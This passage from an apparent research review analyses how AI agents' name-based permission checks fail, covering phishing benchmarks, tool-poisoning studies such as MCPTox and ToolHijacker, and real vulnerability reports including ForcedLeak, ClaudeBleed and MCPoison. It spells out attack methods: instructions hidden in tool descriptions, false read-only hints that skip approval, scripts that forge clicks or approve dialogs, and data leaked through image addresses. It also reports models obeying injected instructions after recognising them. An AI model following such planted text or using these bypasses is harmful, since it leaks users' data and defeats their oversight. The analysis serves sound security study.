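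Giving the models the official domain also often made them more useful. GPT-5-mini failed to sign in to 25.0% of genuine sites without guidance, but only 1.6% when given the domain. General advice to act safely helped much less, and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked slightly more often with it. The two small open models still failed in some cases, which shows the limits of relying on a model to compare domains. An exact allowlist enforced in code would have rejected the misspelled domains whatever the model decided.

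Agents asked only to sort an inbox, with no mention of a login, leaked less but also did less. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted data in 1.8% of phishing scenarios and left 88.3% of the genuine requests undone. In another test, the user had a real task to complete, and the agent could find the correct address in its saved records or an earlier email. These agents apparently have more trouble finding the correct address than refusing a fake one. The best model, GPT-5-mini, signed in at the right site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases.

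### Copied pages and untested names

Other phishing experiments change the story, the page and the address together. In some tasks from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the user asks an agent to follow a link from an email and fill in a form. The attack succeeds if the agent enters card, tax or account details on a fake site, such as one for a tax refund. *LoginTrap* (2026) studies how an attacker can make a login page seem like a necessary step in an unrelated task.

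*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) tested agents against social engineering on reproductions of real websites. The attack success rate was above 70%, calculated as successes divided by successes plus refusals. This excludes runs in which the agent failed for lack of ability, such as by getting lost on the page. The rate is a reasonable estimate of willingness, but it overstates how often such an attack would succeed in practice. *ScamWorld* (2026) is a broader interactive test built from reported scams, with a catalogue of 38 fraud mechanisms in 14 families.

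These designs are closer to real fraud than a test that changes one letter. But if an agent types a card number into a fake refund site, the cause could be the copied design, the false name, the urgent email or the user's instruction to follow the link. Ahmed and colleagues' paired scenarios can isolate the effect of the address, though only for agents that read it as text. They also include a page branded as one service but hosted by another. Claude Sonnet 5 submitted data there in 15.6% of scenarios and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 81.2%.

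None of the experiments tests a false app name or window title on its own. Xu's small window redirected clicks without pretending to be another program, and the altered Android apps kept their own names. We don't know how often a misleading title would make an agent choose the wrong window, or how often the agent would repeat the false name to a user in an approval request. This gap matters less where code compares the name, because a copied title will match whether or not the model can spot a fake.

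### How much the attacker controls

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers by their access to the model. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge such as the agent's instructions, and a white-box attacker has the model's weights. The survey finds that most published attacks succeed with black-box access.

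This classification is less helpful for permissions, because an attacker who knows nothing about the model can still control much of its environment. Xu's attacker, for example, had no access to the model's internals but could run programs on the victim's desktop. The table therefore groups the attacks by what the attacker could change, and shows whether a correct check of the relevant name could have stopped them.

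| What the attacker can change | Attack | Could a correct name check stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content on a page | Pop-up on a genuine site | No, if the pop-up is part of the page |
| Content on a page | Operator's disguised button | Yes, if it checks the origin of the element that receives the click |
| A site of their own | Look-alike domain | Yes, if the user hasn't approved the look-alike |
| An app the user installs | Text that only the agent is likely to see | No, if the user meant to install that publisher's app |
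| A program in the user's session | Window that appears before the click | Yes, if the check identifies the window's owner at the moment of the click |
| A program in the user's session | Invisible layer on a web page | No, the site's name stays the same |
| The agent's saved files | Malicious standing instruction | Only if the instruction can't change the allowlist |

An attacker who can only write page content is the weakest of these but probably the most common, since almost anyone can post a comment or register a domain. The app publisher has to persuade a user to install an app, and Xu's attacker has to get a program running on the computer. More control doesn't always bring a higher success rate, as Qwen's 0% shows. It mainly lets the attacker act behind a genuine name or change the screen at the right moment.

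An attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker knows what the user asked for. The pop-up experiment gave a weak attacker the user's exact request, and success rates fell sharply without it. The publisher of a malicious app didn't need to know the request, because tasks within one app are similar enough for the same false message to work on many of them.

None of these experiments gives the attacker control of the agent's program. The closest is the second stage of AutoRedClaw, where the attacker has already changed the files that the agent loads as instructions. An attacker who could change the program itself might remove the permission check or feed it an approved name. If the check runs inside the agent's process, even a verified identity wouldn't help, because the attacker could make the program ignore the result. The restriction would have to come from outside the agent,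 for example from a sandbox.

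## Experiments on tool names and descriptions

A model uses a tool's description to decide when to call the tool. The program around the model, or a person looking at an approval dialog, may also rely on the description and the tool's hints to judge how dangerous a call would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that programs show users what a tool will do and use its hints to separate read-only operations from destructive ones. Whoever runs the tool's server writes the description and hints, and a dishonest operator has an incentive to make the tool look both useful and harmless.

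Experiments on this text can measure three kinds of failure. In the train-ticket errand, which ends with the agent filing a receipt, they would look like this:

- The model obeys an instruction in some tool's description and emails the receipt to a stranger.
- The model files the receipt with an impostor's tool instead of the expenses service's own.
- The program skips the approval dialog for a tool that deletes old receipts, because the tool's hints describe it as read-only.

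A false description satisfies a permission rule only in the last case. Studies often report a single attack success rate, which usually covers one or both of the other failures. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the outcome of a fully reproducible MCP security evaluation depends partly on how the experimenters labelled the test case.

### Instructions hidden in descriptions

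Security researchers use the term *tool poisoning* for malicious instructions in a tool's description or other metadata. The model reads them once the client connects to the server, before any tool runs.

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) is a benchmark built from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. Each of its 1,348 test cases combines an ordinary request with an extra tool whose description contains a false rule, for example that all emails must go to a different recipient. The attack succeeds if the model then requests a legitimate tool in the way the attacker wanted. Across 20 model settings, the average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Rules that changed an argument of a tool call succeeded most often, at 46.7%.

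Models rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Reasoning raised the attack's success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3 tested, from 14.0% to 41.8% for the smallest. Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

In a successful attack, the poisoned tool never runs, so a rule that blocks unknown tools wouldn't help. A rule that allows the user's email tool would match correctly and let the email go to the attacker. A rule that also checked the recipient could stop the email.

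Those models are now old. In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models with 11 frameworks (toolkits for building agents) and with OpenAI's interface alone (*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, 2026). They tested each combination in 45 scenarios, in most of which the attacker wanted the agent to send a secret file to an outside address. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a result.

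The rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 were below 2%, GPT-5.5 was at 12.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 was at 44.0%. These results don't fit the idea that capable models are generally easier to poison. Newer Claude models did much better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is each company's investment in alignment.

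The low rates may somewhat understate the models' vulnerability, because the scenarios came from published techniques that the models could have seen in training. In 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 also described the text as a prompt injection and then followed its instructions. However, the secret was confirmed to have reached the outside address in only 12.1% of the successful attacks. In 64.9%, the evidence of success was that the model made a call the attacker wanted. Most of these calls went to the attacker's own tools, which only recorded them, but a real malicious server would have received whatever they contained.

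None of the frameworks checked descriptions for instructions, and nine of the 12 set-ups had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length when a tool registers. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios, but also flagged 9 of 125 benign descriptions (7.2%). Six of those nine mentioned another tool on the same server, which often helps the model.

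A false-alarm rate of 7.2% per description is higher than it sounds, because servers usually offer several tools. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), a survey of 98,291 tools, found a median of 11 per server. If false alarms were independent, the chance of at least one on an honest server of that size would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.072)^{11} \approx 56\%$$

False alarms probably cluster on certain servers, so the real figure may be lower. But a client that rejected a whole server after one alarm would still lose many legitimate tools.

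### Winning the model's choice

An attacker can also try to make the model call their own tool. In agents with large tool libraries, a search program often makes a shortlist and the model selects from it. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) describes ToolHijacker, an attack that optimises the text of the attacker's tool for both steps. The attacker can't see the target model, so they develop the text using a substitute. With Llama-3.3-70B as the substitute, ToolHijacker succeeded against GPT-4o in 96.43% of cases on the MetaTool benchmark. The prompt injection defences StruQ and SecAlign failed to stop it, and its success rate under StruQ was 99.71%.

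ToolHijacker is a form of prompt injection, so it doesn't show whether attractive wording alone can get an agent to call a tool. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (2025) tests this more directly, using tools that contain no injected instructions. A language model revises each tool's name, description and parameters to make agents more likely to call it. This succeeded in 81% to 95% of cases across ten scenarios and four agents. The attacker in *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) also aims to make the description indistinguishable from an honest one.

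Such attacks are hard to filter because honest developers also write descriptions to get models to choose their tools. A tool is malicious because of its behaviour, which a scanner can't determine from a well-written description. Choosing the better-described tool is a mistake in itself only if the user wanted a particular provider.

### Two tools with the same name

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani tested that situation in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026). They gave five models a legitimate tool for fetching and storing a dataset and an attacker's tool, and separately varied the name, description and arguments of the attacker's tool. Each model had 50 trials per combination. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's tool and, in brackets, the share of trials in which it asked the user for clarification.

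| What the attacker's tool has in common with the real one | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0% (2%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (20%) | 2% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Name and description | 0% (22%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (46%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (0%) |
| Name and compatible arguments | 0% (22%) | 28% (0%) | 60% (22%) | 12% (0%) | 40% (0%) |
| Name, description and compatible arguments | 6% (94%) | 100% (0%) | 84% (16%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) |
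| Compatible arguments, and a similar description that adds claims of approval | 0% (22%) | 50% (0%) | 42% (56%) | 4% (0%) | 20% (0%) |

Copying a tool's name alone almost never worked, because the models' choices also depended on whether the tool could do the job. DeepSeek V3 chose the tool in the last row in half of its trials even though that tool had an unrelated name, so banning duplicate names would not be enough.

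The 100% results are odd. If a copy matches the original in everything the model sees, the model cannot tell which is real, and a random choice would pick the attacker's tool only half the time. In general, a random choice among one genuine tool and $k$ identical copies finds the genuine one with probability $1/(k+1)$, as *ProbeID* (2026) notes for its own tests. Something else, perhaps the order of the list, must have favoured the attacker's tool. Anbiaee and colleagues did not vary the order, so these figures may not carry over to other clients. They also tested only one task.

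Half of the requests in the experiment emphasised the trusted destination or the intended provider. This couldn't show which tool was the right one, because nothing in the two tools' metadata reliably identified who provided them. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to ask the user, which avoids a silent mistake, but the user needs more information than the model had. If a dialog offers two tools with the same name and description, the user can't tell them apart either. The client knows which connection each tool came from, so it could show the server's address.

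*ProbeID* proposes comparing a tool's responses with those of the known original. In four read-only tests, this comparison distinguished the original from copies that returned altered values. A copy that returned the original's values during the check would presumably pass.

Sometimes code resolves a name clash before it reaches the model. The framework Pydantic AI doesn't allow two tools to be registered with the same name. This blocked all 14 of Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios that reused a legitimate name. Overall, 16.6% of attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded, well below the rate for most frameworks. But the same check would presumably also reject two legitimate servers that each offer a tool called `search`, and the study didn't measure how often this would happen.

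Other programs handle name clashes less safely. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that delegate work to one another by display name. If two agents share a name, the program can send the work to the wrong one. The model doesn't choose the recipient, so a more careful model wouldn't help.

### Tools offered by websites

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to a visiting agent, so the agent can call a function such as `checkout` instead of looking for the right button. The Chrome team announced it at Google I/O 2026, according to InfoQ (2026). Scripts on the page register the tools and can change them while the agent is working.

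On June 9, 2026, Google Chrome (2026) warned agent developers about "malicious manifests", tool definitions that hide instructions in their names, parameters or descriptions. It also warned that an honest site's tools can return hostile text, such as a user's comment. Chrome recommends restricting which origins an agent can interact with, scanning descriptions before any tool runs, and asking the user to confirm actions where needed.

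Chrome also tells developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly states otherwise. A false hint bypasses this safeguard, as it does MCP's defaults. Tools on honest sites can also have ambiguous names. W3C's *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* gives the example of `finalizeCart`, a shopping tool that might show the contents of the cart or buy them.

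Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested attacks in which the attacker controls a third-party script, such as an advertising company's, on an otherwise honest site. The script runs under the site's origin, so a permission tied to that origin would cover the script's tools. The agents had four kinds of task, from searching for articles to updating a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and sent it data from the task.

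| What the attacker did | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered a tool under the expected name before the real one | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put an instruction in the description | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| Put an instruction in a very long description | 35% | 0% | 72% |
| Added only a false read-only hint | 60% | 100% | 100% |

When the attacker took the real tool's name, only the malicious version was available, so the 100% in the first row does not measure the models' judgement. The agents completed 17% of the tasks in that condition, and many users would have noticed that something was wrong. With an instruction in the description, they completed 81%, so the attack is less conspicuous.

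The last row comes from a separate comparison of individual fields, in which a tool with neutral metadata fooled none of the models. In that comparison, a misleading description alone worked 93% of the time on average, compared with 59% in the main experiment, so the rates depend heavily on the set-up. Lee and colleagues showed that a read-only hint can make a model more likely to call a tool, but their agents had no approval step for the hint to bypass. In an agent that also skips confirmation for read-only tools, the same false hint could both lead the model to choose the tool and remove the user's chance to object.

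Chrome's companion guide for websites recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description, partly to avoid triggering agents' guardrails (Google Chrome, 2026). The long description in Lee and colleagues' test had 1,203 words. An agent that rejected overlong descriptions would have stopped that attack, but one that truncated them might not have, because the instruction was near the beginning.

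### Permission rules that trust a tool's own label

None of these experiments measures how often a dishonest server gets past a working approval rule. *MindGuard* (2025), a study of poisoned metadata, excludes the execution of malicious tools on the assumption that ordinary permission systems would easily detect them. That assumption is doubtful if the permission system relies on the tool's own hints.

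If code trusts a read-only hint, a false hint will work every time, so there is little point in measuring a success rate. It is more useful to know how many clients trust these hints and how many of the hints are false. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to answering both questions in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They used AI agents to trace the source code of 41 open-source clients (25 applications and 16 developer toolkits).

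By default, 32 of the 41 clients run ordinary tool calls without an approval step, so an attacker doesn't need a false label to avoid one. Seven ask the user, one lets a language model decide, and Codex's command-line version decides based on the hints. VS Code, one of the seven, doesn't ask about tools marked read-only. A false label can therefore remove a prompt in at least two of the clients.

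One of Shaikh and Montaruli's reports was about tools that change after installation. The maintainers of an MCP toolkit had rejected it, saying that "host-side review of tool calls" protects users. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that most clients don't provide this review unless someone turns it on.

Yao and colleagues then combined 269 destructive tools with each of the 25 applications and calculated what would happen under different rules. The last column covers tools that their search program wrongly identified as destructive.

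| Rule | Destructive tools that run with no enforced approval | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| The client asks unless hints mark the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| The server refuses if it can't ask the user | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

These are shares of tool and application pairs, so they don't show how often users would encounter each outcome. Asking by default would prevent most unapproved calls, but users would be asked many more questions about harmless tools. Making servers refuse calls would block a lot of legitimate work. A server can't see whether the client has already asked the user, so it would sometimes refuse a call that the user had just approved.

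The remaining 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose hints mark them as safe. This share rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients when Yao and colleagues include destructive tools that their search program missed. Both figures estimate how often the rule would fail because of mistakes by honest servers. A malicious server could label every tool as safe. The figures may be slightly too high because some of the "destructive" actions were reversible.

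Most servers send hints, but it is unclear how carefully developers choose them. In the survey of 98,291 tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and only 3.1% were marked as performing a destructive operation. The researchers didn't call any of the tools, so they couldn't check whether the hints were true.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared descriptions with the code behind them. Let $\Phi$ be what a tool does and $\Psi$ its side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere. They count a description as inconsistent if

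$$\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}} \quad\text{or}\quad \Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}$$

Of 17,030 tools that had a description, a language model judged 1,907 (11.2%) inconsistent. The researchers checked 200 of the tools it had called inconsistent and 200 it had called consistent, and found 8 and 5 errors respectively. Applying those error rates to all the tools gives

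$$\frac{0.96 \times 1{,}907 + 0.025 \times 15{,}123}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%$$

so the true share may be slightly higher than reported, though five errors are too few for a precise correction.

Most of the mismatches concerned the tool's purpose, and descriptions often listed functions that didn't exist. Such mismatches can waste the agent's time without making a call more dangerous. About a quarter of the mismatches involved undeclared side effects, which matter more for permissions. According to one tool's description, an order on a trading exchange would need the user's explicit approval, but the code submitted the order without it. That description can mislead a model, a permission rule or a person who relies on it, even if nobody is attacking the user.

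## Vulnerability reports in which a check on a name failed

Flawed checks on names have given agents' permissions to the wrong party in software that people already use. Researchers, software makers and public databases described at least 11 such cases between May 2025 and November 2026. Many of the researchers work for companies that sell security products, so they benefit when a flaw sounds serious. Advisories from the software's maker, and the databases that republish them, are usually more reliable about which check failed and which version fixed it. Some cases have a CVE number, which identifies an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10.

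### Reading the wrong part of an address

Browser Use is an open-source toolkit for building agents that work in a web browser. A developer can list allowed domains, and the agent should then open only those and their subdomains. CIRCL's *ghsa-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025), a copy of the advisory on GitHub, explains how versions up to 0.1.44 misread some addresses (CVE-2025-47241).

The code took the part of the address that can hold user information, the host and a port, in that order. To remove the port, it discarded everything from the first colon onwards. But user information can also contain a colon, between a user name and a password. When it did, the code discarded the host and compared the user name with the list of approved domains. A link with an approved domain as the user name would therefore pass the check, and the browser would still connect to the real host.

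The comparison itself was sound. For a host $h$ and an allowed domain $d$, it required

$$h = d \quad\text{or}\quad h \text{ ends with } \text{“.”} + d$$

The dot stops `myrailway.example` from matching `railway.example`. The code also sensibly refused any address that caused an error, but an address with a user name and password is valid, so it did not cause one.

Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code. In their example, an agent restricted to one public domain could open a service running on its own computer. Companies often protect such internal services lightly because outsiders can't normally reach them. The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.45, and the advisory appeared on May 5, 2025.

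GitHub rated the flaw critical, on the assumption that an attack is easy and exposes a lot of confidential data. GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) gives it a medium score of 4.0, which assumes that an attack is difficult and exposes none. Neither rating reflects how many developers relied on the list of allowed addresses. Browser Use has no list by default and allows every address, so the flaw did not affect developers who had never set one.

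### Comparing only the start of a domain

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could fetch web pages from a set of trusted domains without asking the user. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-24052*, versions before 1.0.111 checked only whether the requested domain *started with* a trusted one, such as `docs.python.org`.

Matching the start of a hostname is a mistake because the registrable domain is at the end. A host called `railway.example.other.example` starts with the railway's domain but belongs to whoever holds `other.example`. Claude Code made this mistake when checking the right text, whereas Browser Use applied a correct comparison to the wrong text.

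Claude Code could therefore have sent requests to an attacker automatically, without the user's consent. These requests might have leaked information, since a web request can carry data in its address. The attacker would presumably also have needed to get the agent to make the request, for example through prompt injection. NVD describes what the flaw could have allowed but reports no demonstration.

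The record appeared on February 3, 2026. By then, users with automatic updates already had the fix, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026).

Both flaws are ordinary mistakes in handling text. They don't depend on how a language model behaves, so a more careful model wouldn't have corrected them.

### Trusting every subdomain

The Claude in Chrome extension had a feature that let Anthropic's website send it a prompt as part of a demonstration for new users. Only `claude.ai` needed the feature, but the extension also accepted prompts from any subdomain of `claude.ai`. Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, reported the problem to Anthropic on December 26, 2025, and calls it ShadowPrompt.

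One of the subdomains hosted code from another company, Arkose Labs, for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. An old version of this code was still online and had a cross-site scripting flaw, which let an outsider make the page run a script of their choice. The script ran under a `claude.ai` subdomain, so the extension accepted its prompts as if the user had written them. The contractor's booking system on a subdomain of `railway.example` would create the same risk.

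An attacker only had to get someone to visit a web page that loaded the CAPTCHA page in an invisible frame. In Koi Security's demonstration, the attacker obtained a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Google account. The extension had over 3 million users, though that figure doesn't show how many were exposed to an attack.

Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day. On January 15, 2026, it released a version that accepts prompts only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. It closed the report on January 27 but reopened it two days later because people with older versions were still at risk from the CAPTCHA page. Arkose Labs removed the vulnerable page on February 19.

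The exact comparison fixed this flaw, but the extension still trusted any script running on `claude.ai` itself. LayerX exploited that a few months later.

### A trusted domain that anyone could buy

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work with a company's customer records. Its pages had a content security policy, which lists the sources from which a browser may load content such as images. The policy was meant to stop pages from contacting servers that Salesforce didn't trust. However, the registration of one listed domain, `my-salesforce-cms.com`, had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for about $5, according to The Hacker News (2025).

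Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, found the lapsed domain and reported it to Salesforce on July 28, 2025, as part of its research on an attack it calls ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions for the agent in the description field of a public web form where potential customers leave their details. When an employee later asked an ordinary question about that entry, the agent followed the instructions, collected email addresses from the customer records and included them in the address of an image. When the browser requested the image from the lapsed domain, the domain's new owner received the data. Willison writes in *ForcedLeak* that the researchers registered the domain themselves and found the leaked data in their server's logs.

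The browser correctly compared the domain with the list, but the list relied on Salesforce's outdated assumption that it still controlled the domain. A web certificate wouldn't have helped, since the new owner could have obtained a valid one.

Salesforce regained the domain. On September 8 it also began to enforce a list of trusted URLs for the agents' output, according to *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025). This limits what an agent can send out even if the browser's policy contains a mistake. But the list is another allowlist of domains, and administrators have to add every outside domain that their agents use (TechNadu, *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*). The registration of one of those domains could lapse in the same way unless somebody keeps track of it.

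In August 2025, Salesforce also began requiring a person's confirmation before Agentforce took certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* describes this as a general precaution against prompt injection. Displaying an image isn't among the listed actions, so these confirmations probably wouldn't have interrupted ForcedLeak.

### Trusting the page instead of the sender

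A browser extension can run its own script inside a web page. The script then shares the page's origin, even though its author has no connection to the website. An agent that accepts commands from any script on `claude.ai` therefore also accepts them from third-party extensions.

LayerX, a browser security company, reported a flaw in Claude in Chrome to Anthropic on April 27, 2026, and named it ClaudeBleed. The extension was meant to take messages from Anthropic's website. As the January fix required, it checked that a message came from `claude.ai`, but it couldn't tell whether Anthropic's code or another extension had sent it. LayerX built an extension with no special permissions that got Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, send an email and copy source code from a private repository.

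Requiring the user's approval didn't reliably stop these actions, because Claude eventually accepted repeated messages of agreement from the attacker's script. When Claude refused to share certain files, the researchers relabelled the "Share" button as "Request feedback" and asked Claude to click it. The false label misled Claude, but only after the check on the sender had failed.

Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that an upcoming version would remove the code that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code but added approval requests in a side panel that other extensions can't control. LayerX found that the attack still worked if the user had turned on the "Act without asking" mode, and that an attacker could also open a session that behaved as if the mode were on. Anthropic did not respond when a news site asked about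 this, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*.

#### Forged clicks on a genuine page

Anthropic also stopped the website from sending the extension arbitrary text and limited it to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. Clicking a button on `claude.ai` starts a task. Browsers record whether the user or a script made the click, but the extension doesn't check. Manifold Security reported this on May 21, 2026.

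In the default mode, the user has to approve the task before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately. Manifold scores the flaw at 7.7 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* notes that Anthropic had limited which requests could be made without limiting who could make them.

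Anthropic closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold's account is unusually well supported here because The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80 and found that the check was still missing. There was no fix as of July 14.

Manifold reported a second weakness, a setting in the side panel's address that turns off permission checks. Only the extension can create that address, so an outsider would need another flaw to exploit the setting. Anthropic argued that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended. That is a fair defence of the current behaviour, but a future mistake elsewhere in the extension could still remove the approval step.

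#### The same design in other browsers

In September 2026, the endpoint security company Forever Security showed that this kind of trust wasn't specific to Anthropic. It used one extension to take over AI features in five products: Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. Each takes commands from one trusted web page, such as `gemini.google.com`. An extension isn't supposed to control the browser, but it can change web pages, including the trusted one. The extension needed two common permissions, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

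The damage depended on what the assistant could do. In Chrome, the extension could read files and turn on the camera and microphone, but it couldn't direct the agent. In Comet, it could read files and direct the agent. In the other three, it could only direct the agent, which still matters if the user is signed in to their email.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw (CVE-2026-0628) in early January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw (CVE-2026-55945) on July 2. The findings about the other three products have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's own account. The severity is hard to judge from the outside. The Edge flaw scored 4.2, but Microsoft paid a $5,000 reward for it. Anthropic paid $600 for the flaw in its product, although the extension could direct the agent in both products.

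#### Dispatch

In November 2026, Forever Security described a similar weakness in Dispatch, the Claude feature for sending tasks from a phone to a computer. Dispatch also accepted tasks from a signed-in session on `claude.ai`, even though the website had no visible link to Dispatch. A script from another extension could therefore send tasks to the desktop app as if the user had sent them.

In the test, the script got Claude to install a software package, which then opened the Calculator app. Claude asked for approval, but the request appeared inside the web page that the script controlled, and the script clicked "Allow". Reading every dialog carefully wouldn't have protected a user, because the script could approve the request itself.

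Forever Security reported the flaw on May 14. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic accepted the report as valid and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found internally. The researchers say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch. In early November the flaw was still exploitable, and Dispatch was closed to new users but available to some existing ones.

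Anthropic fixed ShadowPrompt in 20 days, but the Dispatch flaw was still open after nearly six months. Correcting a comparison is presumably easier than changing which parts of a system trust each other, but that can't fully explain the delay, since Manifold says one extra line of code would reject the forged clicks.

### Approving a tool whose content later changes

Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, can start MCP servers that a project lists in a configuration file. Each entry has a name and a command that starts the server. Cursor was supposed to run an entry only after the user had approved it. But in versions up to 1.2.4, an approval stayed valid even if somebody later changed the command.

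Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, call this flaw MCPoison. Their employer, the security company Check Point, reported it to Cursor on July 16, 2025. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, states in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) that the attacker needs permission to change the files in a shared project, or some way to edit the configuration file on the victim's computer. After a colleague approves a harmless configuration entry, the attacker replaces its command, and Cursor runs the new one without a warning. The attacker can then run programs on the colleague's computer repeatedly.

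Let $n$ be an entry's name and $c$ its content. In effect, Cursor had checked only the first of these conditions and now checks the second:

$$n \in \text{approved names} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad (n, c) \in \text{approved entries}$$

Cursor released the fix in version 1.3 on July 29. Even adding a space to the entry now triggers a new approval request, according to Cyber Security News. This catches any change to the entry, but it also interrupts users for changes that make no difference. Cursor didn't mention the security fix in the release notes, so users who read them would not have known the update was urgent.

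Comparing the configuration doesn't detect a change in the program that the command starts. For example, the command in an entry may run the latest version of a package. When the package's author publishes a new version, the entry stays the same, and the user's approval then covers code that didn't exist when they gave it.

#### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025, this kind of change reached users of an MCP server called `postmark-mcp`. The package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, and was available from npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that secretly copied every email to an outside address, according to Koi Security.

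Postmark says it had no connection to the package and had never published its MCP server on npm. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* explains that the publisher had copied a genuine project of the same name from GitHub. The name was therefore misleading from the beginning, but someone who tested an early version would have found nothing wrong, because the tool did what its users expected until the new version. A publisher can release several versions in one day, so fifteen clean versions don't necessarily amount to a long record.

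No agent's security check had malfunctioned, so agent developers had nothing to patch. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version, so scanners can now recognise it. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi Security says thousands of emails were stolen, but the download count isn't enough to confirm this, because automated systems account for many downloads and one installation may send no email or hundreds.

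A package from June 2026 is a simpler case of a false name. The official MCP server for the Postgres database has a scoped name on npm, which starts with the name of the organisation that publishes it. Somebody else published a package called `mcp-server-postgres`, without the organisation's name. When installed, it sent the computer's name and some details about its software to an outside server, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026). That outside server's address includes the word "canary", so this may have been a test of how many people would install the wrong package. An agent's user, or an agent that installs its own tools, could easily choose an impostor like this.

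### How many cases involved a forged name

The table sorts the cases by the main reason the wrong party got access. It lists ShadowPrompt as a reading error because the check accepted a subdomain that it should have rejected. It lists ClaudeBleed and the three later findings about extensions as hostile content under a genuine name, because the hostile script was in the real page that the software trusted. A more exact comparison of origins wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the browser doesn't give the receiving software the name of the extension that put a script into a page. The table therefore doesn't list them as reading errors, although one could say that the software should have checked the extension's name instead of the page's.

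| Case | Reported to the maker | Fix | Main failure | Did the attacker imitate a name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | By May 3, 2025 | Version 0.1.45 | Name read wrongly | Yes, in the user information |
| Claude Code | Before February 3, 2026 | Version 1.0.111 | Name read wrongly | Yes, at the start of a longer domain |
| ShadowPrompt | December 26, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | Name read wrongly | No |
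| ForcedLeak | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | Owner changed | No |
| MCPoison | July 16, 2025 | July 29, 2025 | Content changed | No |
| `postmark-mcp` | Not a flaw in an agent | None to make | Content changed | Yes, from the start |
| ClaudeBleed | April 27, 2026 | Partial, May 6, 2026 | Hostile content | No, apart from the relabelled button |
| Forged clicks | May 21, 2026 | None as of July 14, 2026 | Hostile content | No |
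| Five browser assistants | Before January 2026 for Chrome | Chrome in January 2026, Edge in July | Hostile content | No |
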